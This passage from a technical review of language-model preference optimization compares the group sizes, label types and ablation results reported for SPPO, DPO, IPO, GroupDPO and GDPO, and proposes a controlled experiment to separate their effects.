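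### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A fixed budget can pay for many prompts with a few responses each or for fewer prompts with more responses. Let T(K) be the cost of one prompt and W(K) the variance of its gradient estimate when every pair is compared. The true gradient also differs from prompt to prompt, with variance V. A budget B buys B/T(K) prompts, so the variance of the batch's average gradient is

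( V + W(K) ) · T(K) / B.

If comparisons cost nothing, T(K) = K, and the part that depends on K becomes

K · V + 4ζ1 + 2(ζ2 − 2ζ1)/(K − 1).

A larger K wastes budget on prompts that the trainer has already sampled, which the term K · V measures, but it also yields more pairs per generation. The two effects balance at

K = 1 + √( 2(ζ2 − 2ζ1)/V ).

Noisier labels raise ζ2, which favors larger groups, while greater differences between prompts favor smaller ones. The next table gives the best whole-number K in the running example, with comparisons counted in the budget. The spread is the square root of V, and the true gradient in the example is 0.0067.

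| Spread between prompts | Soft labels, c = 0.02 | Votes, c = 0.02 | Soft labels, c = 1 | Votes, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 66 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Groups slightly larger than the optimum add little variance. With a spread of 0.02, soft labels and a judge that uses little compute, K = 5 gives 4% more variance than K = 4 for the same budget, K = 2 gives 38% more, and K = 16 gives 2.3 times as much. On these numbers, the usual choice of five responses is reasonable with soft labels, but a method that relies on votes should sample more.

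Language-model gradients for a cooking question and a programming question probably point in quite different directions, which suggests a large V. A trainer can measure V by splitting each prompt's responses into two halves, computing a gradient from each half, and taking their dot product. The average of this product, minus the average for halves from different prompts, is V summed over all parameters.

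The same calculation settles when to skip pairs. If each response has d opponents, the variance for a fixed budget is proportional to

V · K · (1 + cd/2) + (2/d + c) · (ζ2 + 2(d−1) · ζ1).

K appears only next to V, so for any d the best group is the smallest one that gives each response d opponents. That group has K = d + 1 responses, and every pair is compared. An expensive judge is therefore a reason to use smaller groups and more prompts. Skipping pairs in a large group makes sense only if prompts are scarce or the trainer needs many candidates for another purpose.

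The formulas leave out the time spent training on each response. If the 16 minutes of optimization in S-SPPO cover one pass over the two kept responses per prompt, training on a response takes about 0.8 times as long as generating and judging one. Including training time for every response reduces the time a comparison takes relative to a response, which increases the optimal group size.

There is also evidence that some prompts are more useful than others, which the formulas don't account for. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses per prompt, scored each one once with a reward model, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. They called a prompt difficult if its responses had a low average score. For a Llama-3.1-8B model with only supervised fine-tuning, training on the hardest quarter of the prompts gave a length-controlled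 win rate of 24.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Training on the same number of prompts drawn from the other three quarters gave 29.5%, averaged over three draws. The gap was smaller for Mistral-7B, at 26.0% against 28.6%, and nearly absent for the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 34.3% against 34.8%.

Dropping the hardest quarter of the prompts from the full set slightly improved both of the weaker models, and Xiao and colleagues count this as a 25% saving in computation. This requires knowing in advance which prompts are hard. Xiao and colleagues rank prompts by the average score of ten responses, twice as many as training uses, so producing a ranking just for this would take more computation than it saves. Ranking by the five training responses would require no extra sampling, but would save only optimization time, about 4 of the 66 minutes in a round like S-SPPO's. Reusing another model's ranking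 is the better option. Two models' hardest quarters, of about 15,000 prompts each, shared more than 9,000 prompts, compared with fewer than 4,000 expected by chance.

Xiao and colleagues say that ten responses are enough for a stable ranking, and cite a statistical test that compares the distribution of average scores from ten responses with the one from twenty. The test gave a p-value below 0.05, which is evidence that the two distributions differ, the opposite of what they conclude. With 61,000 prompts, even a trivial difference would give such a result, so the test is little evidence for or against a stable ranking. Ranking the prompts twice, from two separate sets of ten responses, would measure the ranking's stability directly.

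Their measure of difficulty needs scores that are comparable across prompts. Win rates within a group are not, because they average one half whether the prompt is easy or hard. A method that trains on such win rates would need an outside opponent to find its hard prompts, such as a fixed response to each prompt from a stronger model.

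## Experiments on sample counts and label types

Few published experiments vary the number of opponents or the type of label, and most of those also change something else, such as the size of the training targets.

### SPPO with two and five responses

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SPPO for three rounds, once estimating win rates from K = 2 responses and once from K = 5. They measured both series of models against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. Before SPPO training, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 17.11%, a raw win rate of 14.72% and an average response length of 1,676 characters.

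| Round | Length-controlled, K = 2 | Length-controlled, K = 5 | Raw, K = 2 | Raw, K = 5 | Length, K = 2 | Length, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.85 | 24.79 | 23.53 | 23.51 | 1,948 | 1,855 |
| 2 | 26.91 | 26.89 | 27.24 | 27.62 | 1,999 | 2,019 |
| 3 | 28.26 | 28.53 | 28.22 | 31.02 | 1,961 | 2,163 |

The text also announces a run with K = 3 but gives no results for it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimated win rate. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rates of the models trained with K = 2 and K = 5 sampled responses per prompt differ by 0.27 points. If each verdict is 0 or 1, a win rate near 28% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of prompts alone. The table has one figure per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The raw win rates differ by 2.8 points, but the K = 5 model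 also writes responses that are 10% longer, and AlpacaEval's judge tends to favor longer responses. Wu and colleagues note that K = 2 lengthens responses less but do not explain why.

A more basic problem is that the ablation barely varies the sampling noise. Both series train on the best and worst of five responses, and K changes only which responses count as their opponents. K = 2 uses the two-response formula, so the best response's one real opponent is the response PairRM selected as the worst. A test of sampling noise would need opponents drawn at random from the policy.

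Noise has little effect in the earlier example of mild preferences, h(y, y') = 1/2 + 0.2 · (u − u'). Both estimates are unbiased there for the best and worst of five. The K = 5 estimate is typically off by 0.026, which is 0.2 times the distance between 1/2 and the average quality of the five responses. The K = 2 estimate is slightly more accurate. It is typically off by 0.022, which is 0.2 times the distance between 1/2 and the midpoint of the best and worst qualities. An estimate from one random opponent would typically be off by 0.058.

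If the better response always wins, neither estimate varies. The K = 2 series is then equivalent to the K = 5 series with η lowered from 1000 to 625, so the ablation tests only the step size.

Wu and colleagues also trained with a step size of η = 100 instead of 1000 and found a similar final win rate, so a reduction from 1000 to 625 is unlikely to change the win rate visibly. Using the average log-ratio on 1,000 test prompts, they estimated that the policy trained with η = 100 had moved much less from the starting model. The step size therefore does affect how far training moves the policy, even though the Adam optimizer cancels much of its effect on each gradient step.

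The two estimates differ in how they divide the push between the best and worst responses. Suppose the best response beats each of the other four with probability 0.9 and those four tie with each other. With K = 5, the targets are +320 for the best response and −80 for the worst, because the comparisons show that the best one is unusual. With K = 2, the targets are +200 and −200, because one comparison can't show which of the two is unusual. This may matter for some prompts, but AlpacaEval scores average over all of them.

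### Soft win rates against winners and losers

Wu and colleagues also ran iterative DPO and IPO with the same starting model, prompts, preference model and method of picking checkpoints. The labels for both baselines record only which response in each pair won. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Round | DPO | IPO | SPPO, K = 2 | SPPO, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.81 | 23.78 | 23.85 | 24.79 |
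| 2 | 24.23 | 21.08 | 26.91 | 26.89 |
| 3 | 22.30 | 20.06 | 28.26 | 28.53 |

At K = 2, SPPO uses a single soft probability per pair and ends six points above DPO and eight above IPO, so its advantage does not depend on estimating win rates from five responses. The advantage could come from the soft label or equally from the loss, since SPPO gives each response its own target while DPO and IPO fit only the gap between two log-ratios. Running SPPO's pair loss with only winner and loser labels would separate these explanations. Wu and colleagues write down that version of the loss but report no results for it.

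The gap may also depend on the settings. The company Snorkel earlier released a model trained from the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO, also using PairRM. Its length-controlled win rate is 26.39%, four points above the third-round DPO model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves. The results of these two DPO models thus differ by far more than the results for K = 2 and K = 5.

Scores from different papers are even less comparable. Wu and colleagues report 38.77% for Llama-3-8B after three rounds of SPPO. Chen and colleagues, in their paper on S-SPPO, report 44.79% for the checkpoint that Wu and colleagues released. Different judge versions or generation settings could explain this six-point gap for what should be the same model, but it means that only comparisons within one paper are useful.

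### Group sizes in GroupDPO

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of responses per prompt on a larger scale, though not to estimate win rates. The prompts came from an existing preference dataset. A collection of other models generated the responses, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scored responses formed a positive group and the lowest-scored a negative group, and the scores were not used in training. The labels are therefore thresholded, and the opponents do not come from the current policy.

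The baseline trains with DPO on one random pair of a positive and a negative response per prompt. The All-Pairs objective averages the DPO loss over every such pair. Three other objectives combine the positive and negative responses differently, such as by comparing the two groups' average scores. Every run, including the baseline, also has a negative log-likelihood term that directly rewards high probability for the positive responses. The benchmark scores below are averaged over mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

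| | Gemma-3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per group | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| All-Pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Range of the four group objectives | 31.8–32.8 | 50.9–52.0 | 57.5–59.6 |

The comparison between All-Pairs and the random pair is the cleanest published test of variance. Leng and colleagues point out that the All-Pairs gradient is the average of the random-pair gradient over all the pairs that could have been drawn. The two methods therefore have the same expected gradient at any given policy, and the random pair only adds noise from the choice of pair. The average target size and the average quality gap between positives and negatives are also the same. Removing this noise raised the score by 3.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.1 for the 32-billion-parameter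 model.

Leng and colleagues write that groups consistently beat single pairs, but in their Gemma results the random pair scores 32.8, level with the best group objective and one point above All-Pairs. The tables list one score per setting without error bars, and for each method the researchers report the better of two checkpoints, so a one-point difference is weak evidence that either method is better.

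The extra responses also take more compute. With groups of 16, All-Pairs trains on eight times as many responses per prompt as the random pair. Spending the same compute on more prompts would also reduce variance, but the experiment does not include that comparison.

Training on only the highest- and lowest-scored responses works better than training on a random pair. For the two OLMo models, this choice accounts for more than half of All-Pairs' gain over the random pair. The loss and the number of responses trained on stay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of training on extremes. It does not test the selection bias described earlier, because DPO uses only the order of the two responses and does not estimate a win rate.

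For OLMo-3-7B, Leng and colleagues also varied the group size from 2 to 16. The scores, which they show only in a chart, rise for most objectives up to a group size of 8 and then level off or fall slightly. The number of positive-negative pairs grows with the square of the group size, from 1 pair at size 2 to 16 at size 8 and 64 at size 16. The leveling off therefore fits the earlier formula for gradient variance, in which the noise from individual comparisons shrinks faster than the other terms. Another possible reason is that larger groups reach further into the same ranked list, so the added responses lie closer to its middle, where the reward model's ranking is least reliable.

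In another experiment, the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, generated eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program checked the final answers. The group objectives scored between 46.6 and 47.6, compared with 45.7 for DPO on random pairs. Removing the negative log-likelihood term lowered every score, by 0.7 points for All-Pairs and 3.2 for one of the others, so this term matters as much as using a group of responses.

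Without the extra term, training lowered the probability of the positive responses under all four group objectives. Wu and colleagues see this weakness in losses that fit only the gap between responses. SPPO gives each response a separate target and may not need the term. It also avoids a memory problem in Leng and colleagues' group losses, which couple all the responses to a prompt, so a simple implementation must keep every response in memory until the gradient is computed. Leng and colleagues solve this by computing each response's weight in a preliminary pass and then training on the responses separately. SPPO can train on them separately without that pass because its targets are fixed before training starts.

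### Soft and thresholded labels in DPO and IPO

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) has the most extensive comparison of label types. It fine-tuned a small language model, PaLM 2-XS, on preference probabilities from the larger PaLM 2-L, averaged over both presentation orders. The thresholded labels were the same probabilities rounded to 0 or 1.

The researchers compared three ways to use the labels. Standard DPO and IPO use the thresholded labels. The "conservative" versions, cDPO and cIPO, use the soft label as the target in the loss. The paper's own versions, GDPO and GIPO, keep the thresholded target and use the soft label to reduce the influence of close pairs. The next table gives the percentage of test prompts on which PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's response to one it had written.

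| | Label | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | Planning | Planning, no labels of 0.8 or more | Planning, fewer confident labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 16.2 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| DPO | Thresholded | 16.9 | 86.2 | 75.4 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 82.8 |
| cDPO | Soft target | 17.2 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 68.6 | 73.2 |
| GDPO | Soft weight | 19.3 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 84.3 |
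| IPO | Thresholded | 20.4 | 91.1 | 80.4 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 58.4 |
| cIPO | Soft target | 19.7 | 90.2 | 81.9 | 55.2 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| GIPO | Soft weight | 21.9 | 92.6 | 87.2 | 58.7 | 54.1 | 61.0 |

Soft labels did worse than thresholded ones on five of six datasets with DPO and on four of six with IPO. This looks like evidence against soft labels, even though the theory of win-rate estimation supports them.

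The likely explanation is that soft targets make training stop earlier. For a pair with a soft label of 0.8, cDPO's gradient is zero once the policy's implied preference probability reaches 0.8. With β = 0.1, the best value found for DPO on the planning data, this happens when the gap between the two log-ratios is ln(4)/0.1, or about 14. DPO with a thresholded label has no such stopping point. The planning results support this explanation. When the researchers removed all labels of 0.8 or more, leaving only smaller soft targets, cDPO's gain over the starting model fell from 28 to 21 points, while DPO's rose from 35 to 37.

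With η = 1000, however, SPPO's K = 2 formula sets a target log-ratio gap of 300 for the same label of 0.8, which training does not come near. The soft label then determines how strongly each pair changes the policy, and there is no early stop. At the start of training, the gradients of cDPO and GDPO are also proportional to the label's margin over one half. With the same β, the two gradients are identical at that point, so the nine-point gap between the methods on the planning data must come from later in training or from different values of β. The cDPO result is therefore weak evidence about soft labels in SPPO.

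The GDPO experiments do not establish the value of soft labels either, because the researchers tuned β separately for each method. On the planning data, the best value was 0.3 for GDPO and 0.1 for DPO. They chose a larger β to compensate for the smaller gradients that soft weights produce, so the step size differs along with the label. They report that the geometric versions' improvements are statistically significant (p < 0.01). The results table has only one figure per method and dataset, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

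GIPO has another problem as a way to find an equilibrium. Its loss multiplies the squared error by (2h − 1)², so at the start of training each pair influences the policy in proportion to its squared margin. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and C beats A with 0.6, the equilibrium gives C a probability of 0.67. Squaring the margins raises this to 0.89, and B then wins 57% of its comparisons against the resulting policy. This policy is closer to the equilibrium than the thresholded result, against which A wins 60%, but it gives C too much probability rather than too little.

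The researchers' evaluation also favors thresholding, because they always took the most likely next token and so tested only the top of the distribution. In a small simulation with 100 possible actions, cDPO matched the training distribution accurately, but its most likely action had a low reward because that action was common in the data. DPO and GDPO put more probability on high-reward actions. Sampled responses are a better test of a method that seeks an equilibrium, since the equilibrium may be a mixture.

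The researchers also used each trained policy's implied probabilities to predict which of two responses PaLM 2-L would prefer. cDPO, which uses soft targets, was the most accurate on average. DPO's accuracy was 94.0% on pairs like those in training, but fell to 61.6% on pairs with responses from GPT-4 and 66.3% on pairs with responses from GPT-3.5. Rounding the targets thus made the policy worse at predicting preferences but often improved its top response, much as Xia and Wainwright found for ordinary classifiers.

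### What differs between the runs

The table lists what each experiment changes besides the factor of interest, and which possible cause it can isolate.

| Comparison | What else changes | Cause it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, K = 2 and K = 5 | Target size, and its division between the two responses | None |
| SPPO, and DPO or IPO | Loss, label type and tuning | None |
| All-Pairs and a random pair | Compute per prompt | Variance, at unequal compute |
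| Best-against-worst and a random pair | Nothing else | Training on extremes |
| Group size from 2 to 16 | Compute, and perhaps label reliability | None |
| IPO and cIPO | Size of the targets | Label type and step size together |
| DPO and GDPO | β | None |
| S-SPPO and SPPO | Average size of the targets | None |

None of these experiments changes the number of independent opponents behind a win rate while keeping everything else fixed.

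### An experiment that would separate the causes

Such an experiment could use SPPO's first round, where every run starts from the same policy and can share the same data. For each of 20,000 prompts, the model would generate five candidate responses and, separately, 16 opponents. PairRM would compare every candidate with every opponent and the candidates with each other, a total of 90 comparisons per prompt. The stored probabilities would be enough to compute the targets for every run.

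The baseline would train on two random candidates per prompt, with win rates estimated against four of the stored opponents, soft labels and η = 1000. Each of the other runs would change one setting.

| Change from the baseline | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| 1 or 16 opponents | Opponent noise |
| Votes sampled from PairRM's probabilities | Vote noise |
| Thresholded labels | Rounding and larger targets together |
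| Thresholded labels, with η lowered until the average target matches | Rounding alone |
| η = 800 or η = 500 | Step size |
| Best and worst of the five candidates, four fresh opponents | Training on extremes |
| Best and worst of the five, each scored against the other four candidates | Selection bias, compared with the row above |

The two lower values of η are the effective step sizes that the self-comparison produces at K = 5 and K = 2. Including them shows whether this reduction in step size matters. SPPO uses the targets in the last row with η = 800.

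If variance limits performance, the run with one opponent should do worse than the run with 16, and sampled votes should do worse than soft labels. If only the size of the targets matters, the runs with lower η should differ from the baseline, and the run with one opponent should match it. All ten runs could also agree, since errors in the targets for different prompts partly cancel during training. In that case, one opponent per response would be enough, and developers could skip generating the others.

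The experiments need a moderate amount of compute. At the speeds Chen and colleagues measured for S-SPPO, and if a comparison takes 2% as much compute as generating a response, producing the shared data would take about 3.6 hours. Training ten settings with five random seeds each would take another 13 hours. The seed should also determine which stored opponents a run uses, so that each repetition has new sampling noise in its targets.

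Five seeds may be too few. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, an experiment with five seeds per setting has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.8 points. Having the same chance of detecting a one-point difference takes 16 seeds per setting. The evaluation also needs more prompts. With 10,000 held-out prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts is about half a point, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 points for AlpacaEval.

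PairRM should judge the sampled responses in the main comparison, because the experiment tests how well training optimizes the game that PairRM defines. With a stronger judge, the results would also depend on PairRM's biases, such as a preference for longer responses, though that judge could serve as a separate check. The experiment should also record how far the log-ratios move toward their targets. Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that optimize win rates directly can underperform because the optimization is difficult, and that how well a method optimized its objective predicted performance better than which objective it used. If the log-ratios move only a small part of the way to their targets in every run, a better estimate of the target can't help much.

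A one-round experiment cannot show effects that build up over several rounds. In the ablation by Wu and colleagues, for example, the difference in response length between K = 2 and K = 5 was largest in the third round. Testing for such effects requires each setting to generate its own responses after the first round, so it would be sensible to continue only the baseline and the two or three runs that differ from it most.
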